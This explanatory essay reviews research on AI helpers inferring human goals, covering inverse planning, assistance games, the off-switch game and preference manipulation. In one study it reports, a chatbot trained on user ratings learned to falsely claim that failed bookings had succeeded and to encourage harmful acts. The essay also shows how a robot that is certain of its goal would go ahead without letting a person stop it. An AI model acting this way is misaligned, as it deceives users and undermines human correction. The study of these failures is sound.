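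Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, modelled people who plan badly. In their model, a person searches for a plan until a limited, random amount of effort runs out, carries out the partial plan, and then plans again. The observer keeps a set of guesses, each a goal and a partial plan, and gives more weight to those that fit what the person does. It extends a guessed plan only when the person reaches the end of it or does something unexpected, which saves a lot of computation.

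One test world was a maze with coloured gems behind locked doors, where each key worked only once. In one case, the agent wanted the blue gem but used its first key on a nearby door and could no longer reach the gem. The algorithm still inferred that the agent wanted the blue gem. A model that relies only on softmax noise handles such mistakes worse, because it places the randomness in each step and not in the planning. When an agent turned back for a forgotten key, the softmax model attributed this to chance and still favoured the same gem as before.

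Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their method with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which computes a softmax policy for every goal in advance. Three-quarters of the way through each sequence of actions in a maze, their method ranked the true goal first 74% of the time. The older method did so 33% of the time, which is chance with three gems. In a task about attacks on computer servers, with 20 possible goals, the figures were 87% and 5%. The older method was more accurate in a small taxi world, 92% to 67%, because it could work through every situation. It also did slightly better in the maze, at 80%, when the researchers gave it the situations that would come up, which a real observer can't know in advance.

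In a pilot study with eight people, the new method's inferences correlated at 0.89 with human ones, compared with 0.51 for the older method with that advance knowledge. The sample was small, and the observer always chose from a short list of goals.

### What she says as well as what she does

People who expect help usually ask for it. Ana is more likely to say "Can you give me a hand?" if she is heading for a door she can't open, even though the question doesn't mention a garden or a box. Suppose she would say it with probability 0.3 if she wants the garden and 0.05 otherwise. If she says it after taking one step, the probability that she wants the garden rises from 0.8 to 0.96.

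*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes a helper called CLIPS built on this idea. CLIPS assumes that the person plans for both of them, carries out her part of the plan and mentions some of the helper's part. A large language model estimates how likely her words would be if she had a given plan. CLIPS then uses Bayes' rule to infer her goal from her words and actions together, and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost of reaching that goal.

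When CLIPS updates its beliefs about Ana's goal, it must leave out its own actions. If it treated the joint plan as the cause of both its actions and Ana's, it would count its own inaction as evidence that she had a goal that needed no help, and so it would continue to do nothing.

The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 problems in a two-player version of the gem maze and 25 in a simulated household. In the maze, they compared it with other systems, including versions of CLIPS that used only words or only actions, a helper that took instructions literally, and GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that can read images. They also gave the problems to 100 people.

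| Maze problems | Probability given to true goal | Share of chosen help that was right | Share of right help chosen | Person's costs (CLIPS = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.18 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.46 |
| Literal, efficient | – | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.58 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | – |
| Human participants | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – |

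CLIPS couldn't have reached 1 in the first column because some problems don't contain enough information to settle the goal. In the household, it gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 for the version that used only words and 0.25 for the version that used only actions. GPT-4V's scores are a poor guide to current models, but the comparison between CLIPS and its cut-down versions doesn't become outdated in the same way. It supports the claim that words and actions are much more useful together than either is alone. An earlier study, *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023), found that instructions also helped both people and the model settle on the true goal sooner.

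CLIPS can help without knowing the goal. In one problem, a person asks it to open a red door when there are two, and it chooses the one that leads to both of the gems she might want. But it never asks which gem she wants. It also has to go through every possible goal one by one, which works for four gems, but the things people want in ordinary life are too many to list.

### Letting a language model set up the problem

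CLIPS needed a person to specify the possible goals and how keys and doors worked. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to supply this kind of information. Given a story and a question about what somebody in it thinks or wants, the language model selects the relevant mental states, suggests a few possible values for each, and estimates the probabilities for Bayes' rule. If the answer is too uncertain, the system adds another mental state or includes earlier parts of the story.

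In one example, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her knowing, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. The system has to estimate whether she believes the roses are fresh. Its first attempt leaves out what she does and gives a probability of 0.5. It then adds her goal and her action, which help because a florist making an anniversary bouquet wouldn't normally use roses she thought were ruined.

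Across five sets of theory-of-mind questions, AutoToM averaged 80.9% correct. GPT-4o, the language model it ran on, scored 63.4% by itself. The gain was small on short stories (86.9% against 82.4%) and large on long descriptions of household activity (75.5% against 44%). Models that the researchers specified by hand scored slightly higher, at 82.7%.

AutoToM's rule for choosing a model is a weak point. It scores each candidate by how certain its answer is, minus a penalty for complexity, but a model that omits something important can give a wrong answer with high certainty. The researchers report that the system sometimes misses relevant mental states, and that the language model's probabilities can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar.

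*MindZero*, a 2026 project that shares authors with AutoToM, uses a score that doesn't reward certainty for its own sake. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train a model to watch someone and list her possible goals with probabilities. The reward is

$$\sum_i q_i \log\big[P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}_i)\,P(\text{goal}_i)\big] - \sum_i q_i \log q_i$$

where qᵢ is the probability that the model gives to goal i. The first sum favours goals that explain what she did, and the second favours keeping several possibilities open. After Ana's first step, a model that said the garden was certain would score −1.32, and one that still gave each room a third would score −1.61. The best possible score, −1.10, goes to the model that reports exactly what Bayes' rule gives, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. So training can teach good inference from behaviour alone, without anyone labelling what people really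 wanted, provided that the estimates of how people with each goal would act are sound.

The trained model produces an answer in one pass, which is fast enough to help someone while she works. Zhang, Lu and colleagues report that it was faster and more accurate than model-based methods, and that it helped real people effectively. They also point to a trade-off in when to start helping. A helper that waits too long has little left to do, but one that commits to a goal early may choose the wrong one and lose more time than it would have saved.

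### A game with one secret

So far Ana has acted as if nobody were watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which shaped much of the later work, treats the person as a player too. In its model, now usually called an assistance game, a human and a robot act in the same world and see each other's actions. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state of the world s, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R, and θ, which describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot has only a prior over it. The best pair of policies maximises the total expected reward, with later rewards usually counting for a little less.

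In an assistance game, the robot's objective is always to get the human what she wants, and only its beliefs about what that is change. If it watches her make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring her coffee, but it shouldn't come to want coffee itself.

In the formula V = u + a × u_Ana, this robot's own payoff, u, is zero. So it would push the box even if the chance of helping Ana were one in three, or one in a hundred, unless pushing had some downside for her. A designer who cares about battery use has to include it in the shared reward.

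Learning θ helps such a robot earn reward, so it has a reason to watch and ask without being programmed to be curious, and the human has a reason to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

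Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she thought only about her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that expects her to think that way would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. An observer who assumes that every action is the person's best move in isolation misses this kind of teaching.

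In simulations of robot navigation, the robot learned the reward much better from humans who taught in this way than from humans who went straight for the best spot. It learned best when it assumed the human was moderately rational. If it assumed the human acted randomly, it learned nothing, and if it assumed the human was perfectly rational, too many different rewards predicted the same path.

Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that when a machine serves several people, their incentive to teach it what they want can turn into an incentive to mislead it.

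### Why a helper might let itself be stopped

Uncertainty about θ also gives the robot a reason to defer to the human. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or let the human decide. Suppose the robot is about to throw out a stack of papers. It estimates an 80% chance that Ana wants them gone, which would be worth 4 to her, and a 20% chance that they are notes she needs, in which case she would lose 6. If the robot acts at once, the expected value to her is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it tells her its plan and lets her stop it, she stops it only when the papers are her notes, so the expected value is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2.

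If a person always judges correctly, the value of letting her decide is the average of max(U, 0), where U is what the action is worth to her. That is at least as high as the average of U, the value of acting without asking, and at least 0, the value of not acting. So a helper whose only goal is to serve her never loses by letting her decide.

Ana may also judge wrongly. If she does so a fraction e of the time, deferring is worth 3.2 − 4.4e, which beats acting at once only if e is below about 27%. If the helper became 99% sure that she wanted the papers gone, deferring would be better only if e were below about 1.5%. If it were certain, even mistakenly, any chance of an error on her part would be a reason to go ahead without her. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that a robot never disables its switch when the human is fully rational, but when the human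 is less than fully rational, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

### A game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

For years researchers solved assistance games only in toy worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) moved to the building game Minecraft, where a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The pair gains a point each time either of them correctly places or removes a block, and loses a point for each mistake.

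An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, hardly helped. Its early guesses about where blocks should go were mostly wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for blocks it placed itself, which helped a little, but they warn that such an assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks instead.

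Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, which mastered Go and chess by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero requires known rewards and outcomes, but here both depend on a goal that the assistant can't see. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict the person's building plan, block by block, and their next action, then searches using those predictions. With a simulated builder, it built 27% of the house and cut the builder's actions from 200 to 158. The best version of PPO built 7% and cut them to 191.

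The assistant also needs a realistic simulated person to practise with. Simulated builders trained only to earn reward worked much faster than real people and predicted their actions badly. Builders trained only to imitate recorded players predicted people's actions well but worked too slowly, because their small errors accumulated. The best practice partner combined imitation with planning, much as inverse planning models people as mostly but not perfectly sensible.

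Real people then built the same house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human assistant, and with an assistant that had learned by imitating the expert. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitator 1.7 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it used corrections. If the walls were too tall and the person removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

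Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare their method with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual last stage in training chatbots, because that doesn't fit the game easily. The players also had a blueprint to follow, which gave the assistant a more definite goal to discover than it would have with Ana, who asks for whisky that she knows will harm her.

### Back to asking questions

Laidlaw and colleagues suggested training chatbots on assistance games, with language models playing the users. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same framework to language models without any training. Its system, REVOIR, does the calculation in the table about Ana. A language model lists what the user might mean, with weights, and simulates the user's answer to each question the system could ask. The system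 asks a question only if the improvement it expects in its later action outweighs the trouble of answering.

On household tasks where simulated users had preferences about how things should be done, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. A system trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about six points better than a policy of always asking. In a separate test with ambiguous factual questions, users could easily correct a wrong answer, and REVOIR often answered first instead of asking. General-purpose reasoning models didn't adapt in this way, and they asked fewer questions the more they reasoned. The users in these tests were also language models, so the results don't show how well REVOIR would work with people who answer vaguely or lose patience.

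Two theoretical papers study when such games can be solved efficiently. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives a method that is fast enough to run during the interaction, and exact when a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty, as one truthful answer from Ana would. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) considers a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly and both learn as they go. It gives efficient algorithms whose average reward, over many rounds, approaches at least 63% of the best achievable. The average reward reaches that level faster if the two agree beforehand on a code that links the person's actions to what the assistant should do.

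## What goes wrong when a machine acts on an inferred goal?

When Ana steps towards the garden door, a helper that uses inverse planning concludes that she probably wants to go into the garden. That conclusion depends on β being positive in the softmax rule. If β were negative, she would tend to choose actions that work against her goal, and the same step would suggest that she wanted to stay out of the garden.

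### Wanting the garden, or avoiding it badly

One person in the hall wants to reach the garden and has a β of 1.04, while another wants just as strongly to avoid it and has a β of −1.04. The softmax rule depends only on the product of β and Q, so the second person's two minus signs cancel, and both people step towards the garden door with a probability of 0.8. A helper that initially gives the two explanations equal probability will still do so after observing a thousand steps.

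*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how general this problem is. The paper describes a person by a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). Even if the observer knew what she would do in every possible situation, any reward function would still fit, because some planner would produce the same behaviour from it.

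Some of these explanations are absurd. Ana might want nothing and just behave this way. She might want to do exactly what she does at every moment, and so never make a mistake. Or she might hate everything she does and reliably pick the worst option. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the natural response of preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help.

They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation of Ana's behaviour contains enough information to compute that behaviour, and a few more lines of code turn the behaviour into any of the three absurd explanations. Turning a sensible explanation into its exact opposite takes only two minus signs. The absurd explanations are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest one.

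The sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to record how strongly each bias affects her. In one experiment the paper cites, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need many such details. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer. Their result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation was the shortest.

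They respond that a helper needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare this to Hume's point that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be. People must already share such assumptions, because they constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes and often agree. Ruling out the garden-avoider takes only the weak assumption that people tend to choose what they want. So the theorem shows that goals cannot be inferred from behaviour alone, but it gives little reason to doubt that Ana wants the garden.

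A helper that also needs to know how much Ana wants something must assume more. Suppose all the doors are open and Ana chooses a room by the softmax rule. She picks the garden 79% of the time if it is worth 4 more to her than the other rooms and β is 0.5, but also if it is worth only 1 more and β is 2. Now suppose the box is back, and the helper knows she wants the garden and gives her gain a weight of 0.5. Pushing is worth 2 to the helper in the first case and 0.5 in the second, against a loss of 1, so it should push only in the first. This kind of ambiguity therefore matters to a helper that weighs her gain against its own. Armstrong and Mindermann call it unproblematic because rescaling a reward function doesn't change the person's ranking of outcomes, but that is true only for a helper with nothing of its own to lose.

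### One misunderstanding, three steps

A helper that assumes people mostly pursue their goals still needs a model of the mistakes they make. The softmax rule adds randomness to each step separately, so a helper that uses it misjudges people who make one mistake and then act on it consistently.

Suppose Ana wants the study but has mixed up its door with the garden door, and takes three steps the wrong way. Under the softmax model, each step multiplies the odds of the garden over either other room by eight, so after three steps the helper is 99.6% sure she wants the garden. If it allowed a 5% chance that she had confused those two doors, it would be only 95% sure, and further steps could never take it above 95%. As with the stack of papers, a helper defers less when it is more certain. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a wrong model of what people want can lead to disastrous decisions made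 with high confidence.

One remedy is to model people's mistakes. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin et al., 2021) extends the earlier model, in which people plan only as far as limited effort allows. It adds two more kinds of error. At each step, a person may temporarily confuse her goal with a similar one, and she may carry out an action she didn't plan.

In one task, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. It builds "paer" and later corrects itself. People who watched recognised the goal as "pear" once all four letters were in the stack, and so did the new model. The softmax model favoured words like "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". In the gem maze, people and the new model still recognised the agent's original goal after it wasted a key, as the earlier model had done, while the softmax model shifted towards the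 only gem the agent could still reach.

Across all the examples, the new model's inferences correlated at 0.87 with those of 18 people in the maze and at 0.86 with those of 27 people in the block task. In the maze, models that allowed only for slips of action did slightly better than the new model when slips were the only mistakes, but much worse when the agent had planned badly. The test measured agreement with human observers and did not involve helping anyone.

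The participants could infer the goal despite an error without knowing what kind of error it was. They noticed that something had gone wrong in 81% of the maze examples that contained a mistake and 70% of the block examples, but they identified slips of action correctly only 20% of the time. A helper may therefore need only a rough model of error, provided the model includes the right kinds.

Alanqary and colleagues chose the kinds of mistake in advance, and a longer list would still be incomplete. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that learning people's biases from data without constraints leads back to Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. As a constraint, they propose resource rationality, which treats mistakes as what a sensible person with limited time and attention would produce. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning.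 This principle suggests which errors to look for, counts against the idea that Ana works hard to defeat herself, and gives more weight to choices she made after long thought. Armstrong and Mindermann had already doubted that it could work in practice. They also objected that it assumes people's goals are roughly those of evolution, but this objection applies mainly to versions that explain biases by the conditions in which humans evolved.

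A model can also err by assuming that a person has a definite preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a materially secure one without political freedom. She may be unable to say that either is better. If she chooses the secure country, a model that assumes softmax choice infers that she prefers security, though she could just as reasonably have chosen the democratic one.

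### Changing the person to fit the help

So far the helper has only watched Ana before acting, but its actions can also affect what she wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up content with the diet she had wanted to give up, so the assistant has done well if it is judged by what she wants at the end.

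Reinforcement learning usually describes a problem as a Markov decision process. This consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads to each state, and a fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a changing variable, θ, for the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how she evaluates things, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Actions can change θ, so the same event can get different scores from the same person at different times. The designer has to decide which scores count. One option, called real-time reward, scores each moment by what the person thinks at that moment:

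$$U = \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Suppose a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first showing scores −100 but turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, so every later showing scores 100. Leaving him alone scores 0, while showing him the theories scores a total of 0 after two showings and 100 after three, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead converts him.

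Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives of this kind.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converts Bob if there is time for it to pay off |
| Final reward | The person as she ends up | Converts Bob even with a single step |
| Initial reward | The person as she starts | Locks in her starting views, good or bad |
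| Natural shifts | The person as she would have become without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on that |
| Constrained real-time | As real-time, but the system may not alter how she would have changed | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | The person now, ignoring the future | Can still influence her, and is less capable |
| Privileged | Whichever version of her the designer considers right | Somebody has to choose that version |
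| ParetoUD | Every version, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | May allow only inaction |

Initial reward is less safe than it looks, because the system can change the person's mind as a side effect even though it gains nothing from doing so. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes.

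Limiting how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. It protects Bob, because the system benefits from converting him only after three steps. But clickbait benefits the system immediately and loses the user's trust later, so a recommender with a short planning horizon uses clickbait that one with a longer horizon would avoid.

The last objective in the table is the paper's best reply. It lets the system influence someone only if every version of her, before and after the influence, would judge the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, the system picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This allows some beneficial influence without a definition of legitimate influence. In Bob's case, however, only doing nothing passes. So the designer must choose between a system that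 often does nothing and one that relies on somebody's judgement about which influence is acceptable.

Carroll and colleagues argue that the mathematics can't always determine whether the influence is desirable, because a different story with the same numbers can make it look desirable. For example, Bob could be a boy who hates piano practice and comes to love it. Their deliberately simple examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the designer already knows what every version of the person wants, which makes the problem easier than it is in practice.

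### Evidence from chatbots

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book travel with a tool that always failed, and users couldn't see the failure. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, it learned to encourage users who wanted to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs. When only 2% of those users would reward such encouragement, the model learned to recognise them and behaved well with the rest.

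Adding safety training did little to stop this, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Filtering out bad conversations with another language model worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Approval was a proxy for having helped, and the models mostly learned to win it without changing what anyone wanted. In the case closest to Alice's, undecided users asked whether to try something harmful. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, because users who went ahead had a good experience and then gave higher ratings. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup was unrealistic.

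For a deployed system, the best evidence is observational. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The conversations came from about a week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic. The most common severe type was potential distortion of beliefs, for example by confirming a user's delusions, which occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for distortion of any type occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

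Sharma and colleagues found signs that some users had acted on false beliefs or sent messages they later regretted, but they detected no case in which a user's value judgements had become distorted. Single conversations would rarely reveal one. The study therefore doesn't show a deployed chatbot changing people's goals to make them easier to satisfy, but it does show that the incentive exists, because users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that the raters flagged as moderate or severe. In a separate test, a model trained to score responses for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness sometimes gave a higher score to the more distorting response.

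As *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues, people construct preferences through interaction. An assistant that looks only at whether it satisfies expressed preferences therefore can't distinguish respecting someone's agency from getting her agreement by shaping what she wants.

### When she wants the wrong thing

Suppose the helper has inferred correctly that Ana wants the whisky and did nothing to create the wish. Fetching it may still be bad for her. (A correctly inferred goal can also harm a bystander, but here only Ana is at risk.)

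Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that satisfying preferences is a poor general aim for an assistant, although it works well enough for narrow tasks such as buying groceries. Preferences come from a person's reasons and values and change with her circumstances. They cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's point that people adapt their preferences to what is available to them. Someone who has lived for years under oppressive conditions may stop wanting what those conditions deny her, and a helper that inferred her goals perfectly would then help keep her deprived.

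One partial solution is to serve a person's informed preferences, which are what they would want if they knew more or had thought harder. This works for the man who mistakes petrol for gin, but not for Ana, who already knows what the whisky will do. More generally, it doesn't work when addiction or drift has changed what someone wants, because the new preferences may be just as informed as the old ones.

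The helper could instead refuse for Ana's own good. The objection is that this is paternalistic, partly because the helper may be wrong about what is good for her. Her behaviour is evidence of what she wants, and she can correct a mistaken guess. What is good for her is harder to observe, and her disagreement doesn't settle it, so the helper would need even stronger normative assumptions than it needed to infer her goal. Better prediction would make mistakes less likely, but the objection is also that the choice belongs to Ana even if the helper is right.

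Sharma and colleagues give a version of the second part. They say each person must discover her own values, so an AI that substitutes its value judgements for hers, however well-intentioned, risks disempowering her. But they also count someone as disempowered when her actions don't match her deeper values. If Ana values staying sober more than having a drink tonight, a helper that fetches the bottle helps her act against her deeper values.

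Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that assistants should meet the standards of a good assistant instead of maximising anyone's preferences. Such an assistant admits that it may not know what the user wants. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision instead of trying to optimise her life. It can put her values ahead of an immediate request, and it lets those values change without manipulating them. In Ana's case, it could remind her of her recovery, ask if she is sure, and either hand her the bottle out of respect for her autonomy or refuse out of respect for her values. If she had asked it last month to refuse, as Alice did, refusing would be less paternalistic. But the assistant would still have to decide whether last month's Ana or tonight's has the authority, a question to which Carroll and colleagues found no neat answer.

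Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society should decide the standards together, and they don't claim to have a definitive list. To put such standards into practice, they suggest training assistants on people's judgements of what good assistance looks like. Because those judgements are also feedback, an assistant could learn to impress the judges without helping Ana, much as the chatbot in the booking experiment learned to report success when no booking existed.

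## How do people decide whom to help, and at what cost?

People also have to infer what someone wants and decide whether helping is worth the effort, and children do so before they can say much. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) showed 24 infants aged 18 months ten situations in which a man they had just met ran into trouble. In one, he dropped a marker and tried unsuccessfully to reach it. In another, he tried to put magazines into a cabinet and bumped into its closed doors.

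Each task had a control version in which the man did something similar but had no problem. For example, he threw the marker on the floor on purpose, or bumped into the cabinet while trying to put the magazines on top of it. An infant who simply liked picking things up would do so in both versions. In each task, 12 infants saw the problem and the other 12 saw the control. In six of the ten tasks, the infants did the helpful thing significantly more often when the man had a problem, and 22 of the 24 helped at least once. They got no reward or praise, and in 84% of cases they helped within ten seconds, before the man had looked at them or said anything about his problem.

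Warneken and Tomasello gave similar tasks to three young, human-raised chimpanzees. The chimpanzees fetched out-of-reach objects for a familiar caretaker 5, 10 and 9 times when she needed them, and 0, 3 and 0 times when she didn't. They didn't reliably help with the other kinds of problem. They may have given the caretaker less weight than the infants gave the man, or they may have been worse at working out what she was trying to do. A follow-up favours the second explanation. In *Spontaneous altruism by chimpanzees*, Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007) found that semi-free-ranging chimpanzees helped an unfamiliar human as much as infants did, with or without a reward, and even when helping took more effort.

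In the formula V = u + a × u_other, such helping suggests that a is above zero. It is only weak evidence of how large a is, because picking up a marker is so easy that even a tiny weight would be enough.

### Dividing ten units

To measure this weight, economists often use the dictator game, in which one player gets some money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. In most versions the players are anonymous and play once, so giving brings no later benefit. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews decades of such experiments. Many players give something, and the most common choices are to give nothing or half. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the giving, since the average gift was 30.8% of the money in an analysis of more than 3,500 players who had all correctly identified the choice that would earn them most.

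Suppose Tom has 10 units and gives g of them to a stranger. With a linear weight on the stranger's payoff, his total utility is

$$V = (10 - g) + a g$$

Each unit he gives changes V by a − 1, so he gives nothing if a is below 1 and everything if a is above 1. An equal split is never his single best choice, though it is one of the most common choices in experiments.

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that people dislike unequal payoffs. For two people, their formula is

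$$V = u_{\text{self}} - E\max(u_{\text{other}} - u_{\text{self}},\,0) - G\max(u_{\text{self}} - u_{\text{other}},\,0)$$

E measures how much someone minds being behind, and G measures how much he minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that G is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than E. If Tom's G is 0.6, keeping everything is worth 10 − 0.6 × 10 = 4 to him and an equal split is worth 5, so he gives half. If G is below 0.5, he gives nothing. The formula predicts both common gifts, nothing and half, but no gifts in between except when G is exactly 0.5.

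James Andreoni's theory of warm glow, from 1990, holds that people also enjoy the act of giving. In his formula, utility depends on what the giver keeps, the total that everyone gives to a cause, and the giver's own contribution. A stripped-down version leaves out the total:

$$V = (10 - g) + 3\sqrt{g}$$

The glow grows more slowly as the gift gets larger. Giving 2 units is worth 12.2, while giving 5 is worth 11.7. The best gift is 2.25 units.

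The three formulas differ more clearly when the rules change. In the table, a is 0.5, G is 0.6 and E is 0.8.

| Situation | Linear weight | Inequity aversion | Warm glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain division of 10 | 0 | 5 | 2.25 |
| The stranger receives 3 for each unit given | 10 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| A tax first moves 1 unit from Tom to the stranger | 0 | 4 | 2.25 |

When gifts triple, a weight of 0.5 on the stranger's payoff makes each unit given worth 1.5 to Tom, so he gives away all 10 and the stranger ends up with 30. If Tom is averse to inequity, he gives 2.5, which leaves both with 7.5. If he gives for the warm glow, his gift is the same as it was without tripling, because the glow depends only on how much he gives up.

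After the tax, an inequity-averse Tom gives one unit less, and the stranger still ends up with 5. Earlier economists had made the same prediction about public goods, assuming that donors care only about the total. Empirical studies contradicted this prediction, so Andreoni added the warm glow. But a helper motivated only by warm glow would push Ana's box even if it knew that she wanted the kitchen, because its reward comes from pushing.

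No single formula fits everyone. Capraro and colleagues describe an experiment by Andreoni and Miller in which each token given up brought the recipient between a third of a token and four tokens. About 23% of people kept everything, 14% equalised the payoffs, and 6% gave only when the recipient gained more than the giver lost. The remaining 57% fell in between. In another set of dictator games, by Charness and Rabin, self-interest was consistent with 68% of the data, inequity aversion with 75%, and a model that puts positive weight on both players' payoffs with 97%. The 97% figure is less impressive than it looks, because that model allows almost any weight between 0 and 1, and different weights for being ahead and behind.

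Refusals are harder to explain with a positive linear weight. In the ultimatum game, the other player can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing, and people often reject low offers. Under inequity aversion, an offer of 2 out of 10 is worth 2 − 6E, so anyone with an E above 1/3 rejects it. A linear weight produces a rejection only if it is below −0.25, which amounts to spite. The economist David Levine calculated that if people were spiteful enough to reject offers as often as they did, proposers should have offered substantially more than they actually did.

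Levine therefore let the weight depend on the other person:

$$a_{\text{towards } j} = \frac{a_i + r a_j}{1 + r}$$

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the two people's own levels of altruism, and r, between 0 and 1, measures how much person i responds to person j's level. If Tom's level is 0.4 and r is 0.5, he gives a weight of 0.5 to someone whose level is 0.7, and 0.2 to someone whose level is −0.2. To use this rule, he has to judge how altruistic the other person is.

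### Telling a helper from a hinderer

Observers judge other people's altruism partly from their actions. In 2009, Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, modelled this by adding one agent's reward to another's and applying inverse planning. Their helper's reward at each step is

$$R_{\text{helper}} = \rho\,\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{other}}] - \text{cost of own action}$$

The factor ρ serves as the altruistic weight. It is positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer, so the observer has to infer its sign.

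Suppose someone, at a cost of 1, pushes an obstacle away from the garden door for Ana, who wants the garden. An observer initially thinks the person is equally likely to place a weight of 1, 0 or −1 on Ana's goal. Pushing is worth 3, −1 or −5 to the person under these weights, so the softmax rule with a β of 1 gives probabilities of pushing of 0.95, 0.27 and 0.01. After the push, the observer is 78% sure that the weight is 1. Costly help is stronger evidence of concern than free help, since the observer would be only 65% sure if the push cost nothing, because even an indifferent person would then push half the time.

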